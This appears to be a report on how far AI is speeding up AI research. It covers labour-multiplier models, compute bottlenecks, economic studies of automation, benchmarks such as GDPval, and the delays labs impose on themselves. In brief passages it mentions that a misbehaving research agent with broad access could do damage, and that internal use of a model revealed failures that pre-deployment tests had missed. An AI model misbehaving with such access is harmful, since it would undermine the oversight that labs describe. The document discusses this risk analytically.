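Suppose Larkfield's researchers do wait, and AI does 90% of their former work ten times as fast. The overall multiplier follows in three steps:

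- **Labour:** 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.09) ≈ 5.3. This assumes that the 90% is a share of staff time before AI, that the tenfold speed includes checking, and that researchers do the same mix of tasks as before.
- **Algorithms:** 5.3^0.55 ≈ 2.5. This assumes that AI has not changed the amount of experiment compute, and that the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.
- **Overall:** 1 + 0.6 × (2.5 − 1) ≈ 1.9. This assumes that AI has not changed the growth of training compute, and that algorithms would supply 60% of progress without AI.

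With AI doing 90% of the work, the lab's models improve 1.9 times as fast. This figure is based on Redwood Research's best guess for the exponents. Redwood also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give overall multipliers of 1.4 and 2.3.

The 60% is uncertain too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency three- to tenfold. If compute grows 4.5-fold, algorithms account for 42% of progress at the low end of the efficiency range and 60% at the high end. Using 42% would reduce Larkfield's overall multiplier from 1.9 to about 1.6.

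These uncertainties compound. If Larkfield's 90% is a share by number and only 70% by time, the labour multiplier is 2.7. With a labour exponent of 0.3 and algorithms supplying 42% of progress, the overall multiplier is then about 1.15. If instead the 90% is a share by time, AI completes its tasks instantly, the labour exponent is 0.7, and algorithms supply 60% of progress, then the overall multiplier is 3.4.

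### Substitutes and complements

The algorithms step uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics for how inputs combine to make an output:

R = L^a × E^(1 − a).

Here R is the pace of algorithmic progress, L is labour and E is experiment compute, each relative to what it would be without AI, and a is 0.55. Doubling labour always multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, even if the lab already has far more ideas than it can test. That seems to overstate the gain if labour grows a lot and compute does not.

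A more general formula, the constant-elasticity function (usually called CES, for constant elasticity of substitution), lets the usefulness of extra labour fall faster:

R = [a L^ρ + (1 − a) E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a lab can make up for a shortage of labour or compute by using more of the other. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the amount of compute limits how much progress extra labour can produce. At σ = 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. At σ = 0, progress depends only on the scarcer input, so if that is compute, adding labour alone has no effect.

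The same function can describe how different kinds of work combine inside the labour multiplier. The bottleneck formula is the case where σ = 0 and researchers keep doing every task in the same proportions. The multiplier is larger if they can shift towards the tasks AI has sped up, such as by running a quick test instead of debating the likely result. With σ = 1, a tenfold speedup on 90% of tasks gives a labour multiplier of 10^0.9, or 7.9, instead of 5.3.

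### Kwa's inference from code

Kwa starts from the eightfold rise in code merged at Anthropic instead of from a task share. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI speeds up only the coding, the Cobb-Douglas function gives a labour multiplier of

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

The half is a guess, roughly the median of what people told Kwa seemed reasonable. One might expect the result to depend just as heavily on how well code can substitute for other work, but it barely changes:

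| σ between coding and other work | Implied speed-up of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code and other work are complements, researchers soon have all the code they can use, so they spend less time coding. To produce eight times as much code, they would then have needed AI to make coding enormously faster, which would have freed up a lot of time for other work. If code and other work are substitutes, researchers spend most of the week coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects nearly cancel out, partly because the eightfold increase happens to be close to the increase at which they cancel best, about 7.4-fold. With σ = 0, code output could at most have doubled.

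Raising the labour multiplier of 2.8 to the power of 0.55, the labour exponent, gives a research speed-up of about 1.8. Kwa compares this with Anthropic's threshold of 2 and calculates that a labour multiplier of 3.5 would reach it. But the exponent comes from Redwood Research's model, where this calculation gives the multiplier for algorithmic progress, while Anthropic's threshold is for overall progress. If algorithms supply 60% of progress, the overall multiplier is only about 1.5. Redwood Research makes this conversion with algorithms supplying two thirds of progress, and finds that an overall multiplier of 2 would take a labour multiplier of about 5.3.

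Kwa gives three plausible reasons why even 2.8 may be too high. One is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, finished tasks contained 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code when developers could use AI. Kwa gets a labour multiplier of roughly 1.8 to 2.1 by using a central figure of 1.83 for this increase and assuming that AI speeds up routine code more than critical code.

The new code may also be barely useful. One of Kwa's examples from METR is redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. And researchers may spend their time badly, perhaps because coding with AI is fun.

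However, Kwa points out that code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 to 5.8 times the old level between late 2025 and early 2026. AI already wrote most of the code by then, so wordier AI code probably explains little of the rise. AI may also speed up work other than coding. If it made that work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settles on a labour multiplier of around 2.5.

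Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, agrees that a labour multiplier of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on a single measure. Rush estimates that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. Kwa's formula then gives a labour multiplier of about 1.6, close to the 1.55 that Redwood Research guessed in April 2026. If algorithms supply 60% of progress, Kwa's labour multiplier of 2.5 implies an overall multiplier of about 1.4, and Rush's figures imply about 1.2. Anthropic could narrow this disagreement by checking how much of the new code its researchers actually use.

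### Cotra's inference from overall progress

In November 2026 Cotra did the calculation in reverse, starting from METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had about doubled. Cotra widened the required speedup in algorithmic progress from 2.5–3 times to 2–3 times, because the size of the overall speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the labour exponent is 0.5, so the labour multiplier is the square of the algorithmic multiplier, or 4 to 9.

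Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps 10, because a lab that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easier ideas faster. Its staff still grows at about the old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more to maintain the faster pace.

As a rough calculation, suppose that algorithmic efficiency normally triples in a year, and that the effort needed for each further percentage gain rises in proportion to the efficiency already reached. Cunningham and colleagues use equivalent figures in their own rough calibration. After three months at 2.5 times the old pace, efficiency is about 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been, so the lab needs 1.5 times as much research effort to maintain that pace. If all the extra effort has to come from labour, with an exponent of 0.55, the labour multiplier must rise from 5.3 to about 11.

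Cotra notes that 10 is surprisingly close to the figure of about 12 that Anthropic's staff report informally. This is some support for the figure of 10, but people have overestimated their own speedup before, and Cotra says that substantially higher or lower figures are plausible.

The reverse calculation is also much more sensitive to the exponent. If algorithmic progress is 2.5 times as fast, an exponent of 0.7 implies a labour multiplier of 3.7, and an exponent of 0.3 implies 21. In April, Redwood Research criticised Anthropic for estimating that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the uplift Anthropic then observed. Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of four, so the estimate, taken literally, meant a labour multiplier of about 40. By Redwood's account, a multiplier of only about 8 was enough in the AI Futures Project's model. If algorithms supply two thirds of progress,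 a multiplier of 40 implies a labour exponent of about 0.25.

The implied labour multiplier also depends on how much of the speedup is attributed to AI. Lifland and colleagues estimate AI's part at only a factor of 1.7. With an exponent of 0.55 on labour and algorithms supplying 60% of progress, that implies a multiplier of about 4, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

### Is experiment compute a hard bottleneck?

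All of these calculations depend on how much faster thinking would speed up progress if the number of chips stayed the same. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments, so abundant labour would not speed up progress enormously.

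*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute alone. Under that assumption, Larkfield's labour multiplier of 5.3 would have no effect. But the paper makes this assumption mainly because it is plausible and simplifies the calculation, so the model is not evidence that labour doesn't matter.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a more specific reason to expect a bottleneck. Some improvements look modest in small models and become important only in large ones, so a lab may not recognise them without spending a lot of compute. If most gains are of this kind, limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that researchers can learn about model design from small runs if they plan the runs carefully and check their assumptions.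 The method does not yet work well for research on training data. If AI is good at this kind of planning, it can learn more from the same amount of compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs bought much more of it per employee. Using raw compute, they estimated σ at about 2.6, which suggests that labour and compute are good substitutes. But the best models also grew, which made it more expensive to test an idea at close to full size. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many near-frontier experiments a lab could afford, their estimate of σ was about zero.

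The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They cite another estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs.

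Other industries offer a rough guide to σ. Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that inputs are commonly complementary elsewhere in the economy, with an estimated σ of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. That value is a useful middle case, though a factory is not much like an AI lab. The table shows what happens to Larkfield's labour multiplier of 5.3 under different values of σ, with experiment compute unchanged and algorithms supplying 60% of progress.

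| σ between labour and compute | Algorithmic multiplier | Overall multiplier | Overall multiplier with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.2 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.9 | no ceiling |
| 0.7 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The speedups under σ = 1 and σ = 0.7 are similar at first and diverge widely later, so a lab could see a substantial speedup today and still be approaching a ceiling. The ceilings also depend on the starting balance of researchers and chips. If Larkfield had been short of researchers relative to its chips, extra labour would speed up progress more than the table suggests.

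METR's findings imply an overall multiplier of roughly 1.6 to 1.7, which makes a very low σ hard to believe. With σ = 0.5 and no extra experiment compute, an overall multiplier of 1.6 would require a labour multiplier of 11, and 1.7 would require almost 50. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

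But Anthropic may have had extra experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic bought more in proportion to AI's help, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half. METR's finding that training compute did not cause the speedup does not rule this out, because experiment compute is separate.

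Extra compute would also change Cotra's calculation. If experiment compute also rises 2.5-fold above its old trend, a labour multiplier of 2.5, instead of 5.3, makes algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast. Whether the extra compute counts as AI's contribution depends on the definition. If Anthropic would not have bought the chips without AI, their effect is included when comparing its pace with and without AI, but not when estimating what AI would have achieved with the old number of chips.

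Labs could do a lot to resolve the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. With σ = 1 and Redwood Research's exponents, the answers would be about 1.46, 1.37 and 2 times, and the product of the first two equals the third. With σ = 0.5, they would be about 1.38, 1.29 and 2 times, and the product of the first two is only 1.78. Such a shortfall would be a sign that labour and compute are complements, even if the managers overestimated the benefits of doubling anything.

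## Feasible and adopted automation in economic studies

Economists met the same ambiguity earlier, when they studied automation across the economy. A claim about the share of work that machines can take over may mean that machines could do the work, that they could do it more cheaply than people, that firms use them for it, or that output per worker has risen as a result. The first two are capability claims, but the first sets no budget while the second limits it to what the workers cost. The third is about deployment and the fourth is about effect.

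### What machines could do

The best-known early figure, from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), is that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, meaning an estimated probability above 70%. Frey and Osborne first chose 70 occupations they felt sure about and, with help from machine learning researchers, labelled each as automatable or not. An occupation counted as automatable only if the best computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They then trained a classifier on these labels, using nine O\*NET ratings of what an occupation requires, such as dexterity, originality and persuasion, and applied it to 702 occupations.

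The 47% is the share of employment in those occupations, not a forecast of how many jobs would disappear, because the labels did not reflect prices or firms' decisions. Some of the judgements also now look wrong. Frey and Osborne expected creative and social work to resist automation for decades, and gave dishwashing as an example of a job that was easier to automate than public relations. In Anthropic's data on the use of Claude, dishwashers are among the 30% of workers whose tasks hardly appear. Claude does not do physical work, so the data are little evidence about robots, but writing was an early target for automation.

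Ten years later, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated tasks instead of whole occupations. They called a task "exposed" if access to a language model would at least halve the time a person needs for it, with no loss of quality. Human raters and GPT-4 both applied this test to O\*NET's descriptions of American jobs. About 15% of tasks were exposed with a language model alone, and between 47% and 56% were exposed with software built on top of the model.

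Most of that software did not exist in 2023, so the higher figure assumes that developers had all the time they needed to build it. Exposure also covers both models that help workers and models that replace them. Eloundou and colleagues declined to predict when anyone would adopt the technology.

### What is worth automating

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg and colleagues (2024) also considered cost. They studied tasks that computer vision could do, such as inspecting goods. For each task, they asked people who knew the work how accurate a system would have to be, estimated the cost of building and running such a system, and compared that cost with the wages the system would save. Only 23% of the wages firms paid for these tasks went to tasks that were worth automating.

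One of their examples is a small bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save at most

5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year.

A custom vision system would cost much more than that, so the bakers would keep checking by eye even if a camera could do it just as well. A supplier that sold one system to a thousand bakeries could spread the development cost across them, and the checks might then be worth automating with no improvement in the technology. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that even if costs fell by 20% a year, most of these tasks would take decades to become worth automating.

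The 23% figure is probably too low for language models in 2026. The vision systems costed for that estimate needed training for each new use, whereas a firm can use a general language model to summarise a contract without training it. The firm still has to pay to connect the model to its records and check its output, and for a small firm with an unusual task, this can cost more than the automation saves.

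### What people use AI for

Anthropic's Economic Index measures adoption by matching samples of Claude's conversations to O\*NET tasks. In March 2026, Anthropic compared this usage with the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. Language models could speed up 94% of the work in computing and mathematical occupations according to the ratings, but Claude usage covered only 33%.

The two figures are less far apart than they look. Anthropic gives a task full weight if people have automated it and half weight if Claude only assists them. A group of workers who used Claude as an assistant for two thirds of their work, and automated none of it, would also score 33%. The score also leaves out use of other companies' models. Still, much of the gap is surely real. Anthropic suggests that law, special software and the need for human checks hold some uses back. For example, the raters judged that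 a language model could speed up authorising drug refills. Anthropic agrees, but has not seen Claude do this.

The exposure ratings predicted which tasks people would use AI for. Tasks that the raters considered feasible, with or without extra software, accounted for 97% of the usage Anthropic observed.

In its March report on the index, Anthropic (2026) also found that in 49% of jobs, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, a share that had barely changed in three months. This share measures breadth of use, because a task can count even if few of the people who do that job use Claude for it.

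Lack of practice may explain part of the gap between feasible and adopted automation. People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations more often than newer users, by about four percentage points after controls for task, model and country. Claude itself judged which conversations were successful. The earlier users may have learned to use Claude better, but people who got poor results may also have stopped using it.

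For its June report, Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 users on how much of their work AI could already do entirely on its own. Their answers were typically higher than the usage data for their occupations and lower than the theoretical ratings. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. The respondents were regular Claude users, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, so they represent the average worker poorly.

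### From adoption to measured gains

Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, joined several of these steps in one calculation. It takes tasks that make up 19.9% of the economy as exposed, borrows the 23% from Svanberg and colleagues as the share worth automating within ten years, and assumes that AI lowers the cost of those tasks by 14.4%. Productivity would then rise over the decade by

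0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or about 0.7%.

The method holds up better than the result, which depends on the assumed inputs. If half of the exposed tasks were worth automating and AI lowered their cost by 30%, the gain would be about 3%. The calculation also leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of research, which matters most for AI research. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* has since presented an economic model that keeps two of the steps separate. Readers enter one prediction for how capable AI will be and another for how widely people will use it, and see the 2030 economy that the two together imply.

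Effects on employment were hard to find in early 2026. Anthropic's March comparison found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the American workers most exposed to AI, using a method that could detect a difference of about one percentage point. But it found that people aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, a barely statistically significant result.

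The electrification of factories gives a reason to expect such a delay. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the slow adoption of electric motors in American factories to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much. Edison opened a generating station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. The large gain in manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s, when electric motors supplied a little more than half.

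In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The first owners to electrify often replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. This saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was organized. The bigger gains came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and put up lighter, single-storey buildings.

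To get those gains, an owner had to redesign the factory and often build a new one. An owner whose steam-powered building was still sound had good reason to wait until it wore out, so both cost and slow thinking contributed to the delay. David attributes about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the growth in electric motor capacity.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) describes a further delay, which arises in the statistics. Suppose a firm with 100 staff produces 100 units a year. It buys a new technology and moves ten people to redesigning how everyone works, so output falls to 90. The redesign is an investment, but national statistics mostly don't record it as output, so they show productivity falling by 10%. Two years later, all 100 people are back at their usual work and produce 120 units, so measured productivity has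 risen by a third from its low point. The statistics understate the firm's performance at first because they leave out the investment it is making, and later overstate its productivity growth because they leave out that earlier investment as an input. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in a J shape.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock prices to estimate how much investment is missing from the statistics, reasoning that investors pay for a firm's reorganised work as well as its computers. After correcting for unrecorded investment accompanying computer hardware and software, their estimate of American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

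The J-curve is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from low measured productivity in the first few years after adoption. It is also easy to misuse, since a firm that spends heavily on a useless system will have low measured productivity too. To distinguish a useful system from a useless one during this period, an economist needs separate evidence that the firm is building something of value, such as better results in the departments that reorganised first.

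### GDPval and the work it leaves out

If productivity figures arrive years late, testing the models directly might give earlier warning. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, for this purpose. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations, from nine sectors that each supply more than 5% of American GDP. The tasks, such as preparing a price quotation or an investigator's report, take an expert seven hours on average. For an open set of 220 tasks, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

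The best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By February 2026 the top score was 74%, and OpenAI later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model as good as the professionals would score somewhat above 50%. The model that scored 74% won 60% of its comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%, so it was well ahead of the professionals.

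Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) points out that models had matched the experts while the economic effects of AI remained muted, and concludes that GDPval had fallen short as a leading indicator. It suggests that this is because benchmark tasks are cleaner than most real work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval's prompts supply the full context, which workers often have to find themselves, and that the models did worse when the prompts gave less of it.

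Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared GDPval with two other tests of paid work.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Average time for a person | Top score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Digital work in 44 occupations, with only the relevant files | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law, with many irrelevant files | 2 hours | 30% |
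| Remote Labor Index | Past freelance projects, mostly multimedia | 29 hours | 4% |

These tests differ in more than the messiness of their tasks. The Remote Labor Index has many video and 3D design tasks, which models were weak at, and Brand and Burnham suspect that poor tools lowered scores on both of the harder tests. The benchmarks also score work differently. Brand and Burnham expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but think that even a perfect score would mean people delegate more of their work, not that AI does whole jobs.

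Small economic effects could also mean that GDPval is right about what AI can do and that firms have been slow to adopt it. If adoption is the obstacle, AI should do well for people who are already keen to hand work over to it. The Epoch AI researcher who wrote the critique spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get agents to do each of three tasks from the job. Claude Code rebuilt the website for an economic model, but with wrong results and missing features. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article with so many small errors, even after about forty comments, that the researcher would rather have started again. ChatGPT's browser agent invented the footnotes when it copied a finished article to another site, a chore of perhaps an hour or two.

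Epoch AI had no barriers to adoption, so these failures support the explanation that the test was too clean. The evidence is limited because one person tried three tasks with the models of early 2026. The researcher estimated a 50% chance that AI would succeed at the first task by late 2027 and at the other two by mid-2028 to early 2029, but did not expect to lose the job by then. For example, if AI learned to write good questions for Epoch AI's podcast, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

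### Whether adoption will limit AI's impact

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the delays will last for decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates the invention of AI methods, the development of products, adoption by users, and the slower changes in organisations and laws that let a society benefit. Faster invention does not remove the limits on the later stages. A hospital still has to find out whether a system is safe, and a regulator still has to decide who is liable when it fails.

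In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan gives two more reasons. The first is that products often have to learn from their mistakes inside real organisations, which is slow where mistakes do serious damage. A research assistant that writes a flawed summary does less damage than a shopping agent that buys the wrong thing. The second is that as AI takes over some tasks, jobs shift towards whatever it still can't do. He also compares running a company with AI to running one with the internet, in that everyone will need it, so having it will give nobody an edge.

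Narayanan and Kapoor are right that hours of use measure adoption better than the number of users does. By number of users, AI appears to be spreading faster than earlier technologies did. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a computer cost far more than a chatbot account, and that many people who try a chatbot rarely use it. In the survey behind the 40% figure, generative AI's share of working hours was estimated at between 0.5% and 3.5%. However, that survey dates from August 2024, before agents could work for hours on their own.

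AI may also speed up its own adoption. A language model can help write the software that connects it to a firm's records, whereas an electric motor could not help redesign the factory around it. Eloundou and colleagues predicted such a loop in 2023, in which models lower the cost and skill needed to build the tools that make them useful. This weakens the comparison with electricity when the obstacle to adoption is programming or redesigning work, but much less when the obstacle is a licence, a law or a customer who wants to deal with a person.

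Cotra replies that the average firm may be the wrong one to watch. The most cautious adopters determine when AI has changed every job, but the first very large effects require only one place where AI has spread quickly. Cotra mainly worries that companies will use AI almost entirely to build better AI, so that the rest of the world sees little effect until late and then a great deal within a few years. AI companies are early adopters. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked.

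Narayanan forecasts that the impact of AI outside AI companies will be gradual, whatever happens inside them. This is compatible with fast automation of AI research, so small effects in national statistics are weak evidence about how far a lab has automated its own work. Cotra asked what Narayanan would make of internal records that showed AI systems rapidly gaining the authority of team leaders, deciding what to buy and moving large sums of money. Narayanan said this would be really strong evidence and would change many of the views in question.

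## The lags between capability, deployment and effect in AI labs

Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors. AI labs move much faster, but they still face four lags. Once a new model is capable of research work, staff take time to start using it for that work, and their use takes time to speed up progress. The faster progress then takes time to show up in the data, and the public learns of it later still.

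### From capability to internal use

CSET, the Georgetown center that held the July 2025 workshop, reports that companies often use new models for research before releasing them. Making good use of a model takes longer than getting access to it, partly because of tooling. At first, Claude only suggested code, which engineers had to copy and paste. Anthropic says the amount of code each engineer merged began to climb in 2025, when Claude began to run code as well. Better models surely caused some of that rise, but an engineer who has to paste in each suggestion, run it and report the error back is still doing much of the work.

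Team leaders also need time to learn whether they can trust a model. Suppose 2% of the jobs Larkfield gives its model go badly wrong. A team leader who has watched twenty jobs has about a 67% chance of having seen no such failure (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). After a hundred jobs the chance is still 13%, so a careful leader needs a long trial before handing over anything expensive.

A research agent needs access to the lab's code, training systems and computing power. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that this access increases the damage a misbehaving model could do. A security team may therefore hold a model back after the researchers are satisfied with it.

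Then the lab has to find chips to run the model. Todd notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as its predecessor, perhaps because it was about five times as large. If the price reflects the computing power the model needs, chips that could run 1,000 copies of the old model could run only 200 of the new one. A lab might then save the new model for its hardest problems until it gets more chips.

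New models can also arrive faster than a lab can adapt to them. If Larkfield needs six months to fit its tools to a model and gets a new model every three, it never makes full use of any model unless most of the tools carry over.

### Whether labs adopt faster than other firms

AI labs have advantages over their customers in putting models to use. They get each model first, and they employ the people who know it best. If a model keeps misusing an internal tool, the lab can train it to stop, whereas a customer such as a bank would have to write longer instructions or wait for the next version. Much of a lab's work is also software, where agents are strongest and automatic tests catch many mistakes.

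On the other hand, a bank can get more agents just by spending money, while a lab's agents use chips that it also needs for experiments. Suppose Larkfield has 10,000 research chips and uses 2,000 of them to run agents. Doubling that to 4,000 would cut the chips left for experiments from 8,000 to 6,000. With the exponents from Redwood Research's model, the extra agents would have to raise the labour multiplier by about 27% to make up for the lost experiments.

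Checking AI's work is also a heavier burden for labs. A shop can sample an agent's product descriptions and correct the bad ones, but a subtle flaw in a lab's training code could spoil a run that takes months. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) observes that none of the metrics Chan and colleagues propose covers whether staff understand the research that AI does. A lab that required this understanding could adopt AI only as fast as its staff could absorb the results.

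Labs are almost certainly ahead of other firms in letting AI write code and run experiments. It is much less clear that they are ahead in letting AI make expensive decisions, which people still make at OpenAI.

### Delays that labs choose

Some of the lag between capability and deployment is now deliberate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws that would set "speed limits" on AI improving itself, and describes first steps that Anthropic is taking voluntarily. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic calls this an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

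The promise suggests that the ordinary lag is very short, since it would cost nothing if Anthropic normally took a month to put a model to work. But the wait costs much less than 14 days of progress, because researchers can go on using the previous model. If the new model would make progress 20% faster than the old one does, the lab loses

14 × 0.2 = 2.8 days

of progress at the old model's pace.

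Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's offer hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. Häggström optimistically assumes that rapid self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, in which case six waits would add at most 84 days. Anthropic has also postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the postponement, so a delay at one stage can delay the final result by much less.

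OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. The company requires a review, rather than a fixed wait, before a model moves from research to staff use. The review might take a day or keep a model from staff for months, depending on the findings. This makes it more responsive than a fixed wait, but also easier to rush when a competitor is ahead.

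Neither method will catch every problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests. Two weeks of the old tests might not have found these failures, which appeared only when people used the model.

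Labs can also delay the capability itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that in August 2026 the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of safety. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

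### From use to faster progress

Larkfield handed its experiments over to AI in September, and its analysts found the doubled pace the following June. The nine months might have gone like this:

- September and October: staff learn to direct several agents at once, and get less done than usual.
- November and December: the agents run more small experiments, and the lab finds improvements twice as fast as before.
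- January to March: the lab trains a large model that uses these improvements.
- April to June: analysts score this model and the ones that follow it.

The research sped up in November, but no large model reflected this until the end of March. A lab can shorten the delay by applying new reinforcement learning methods to a model it has already pretrained. An improvement to pretraining usually has to wait for the next large run.

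Faster work may also not lead to faster progress. Brinsa points out that preparing an experiment more quickly does not shorten the wait for a training run.

Anthropic's experience gives a rough idea of the lag between deployment and effect. Its code per engineer began to climb in 2025, but METR attributes most of the increase in the pace of progress to AI only by October 2026. These dates put a year or more between the first clear signs of heavier use and an effect mainly due to AI. This probably overestimates the lag, because the models also improved enormously in between. Some of that time was spent waiting for better agents, and a lab that started with the 2026 agents might see results sooner.

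### From faster progress to its detection

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that a benchmark can help detect a faster pace even if it misses important abilities, because the relevant measure is how fast the scores change. Detection still takes time, since every score contains some error.

Suppose a capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, and the pace doubles to 28. Each model's score has a standard error of about 3 points. After one month, the latest model should be only 1.2 points above the old trend, which could easily be chance. Analysts might wait for a gap of two standard errors, or 6 points, which chance alone would produce for about one model in forty. The gap grows by 14 points a year, so it reaches 6 points after

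6 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months.

If the lab finishes a model every two months, the first one past that point arrives at month six, when the expected gap is 7 points. By the time the change is noticeable, the index has risen by 14 points, which would have taken a year at the old pace.

A bigger speedup is easier to detect, but the lab also gets more done while the analysts wait:

| New pace ÷ old pace | Time until the gap reaches 6 points | Progress made by then, at the old pace |
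|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 months | 15 months' worth |
| 2 | 5 months | 10 months' worth |
| 4 | 1.7 months | 7 months' worth |

However large the speedup, the progress made before the gap reaches 6 points would have taken more than five months at the old pace, because 6 points alone would have taken that long.

Analysts can detect a speedup sooner by combining scores from several models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind Epoch AI's index and tested it on simulated data. Using frontier models, they could detect a doubling in the pace of progress about two to three months after it began. In the Larkfield example, a new model every month instead of every two would cut the wait to about four months, provided the analysts knew when the change had started. Pooling models from many companies would supply more scores but could hide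 a speedup at a single lab.

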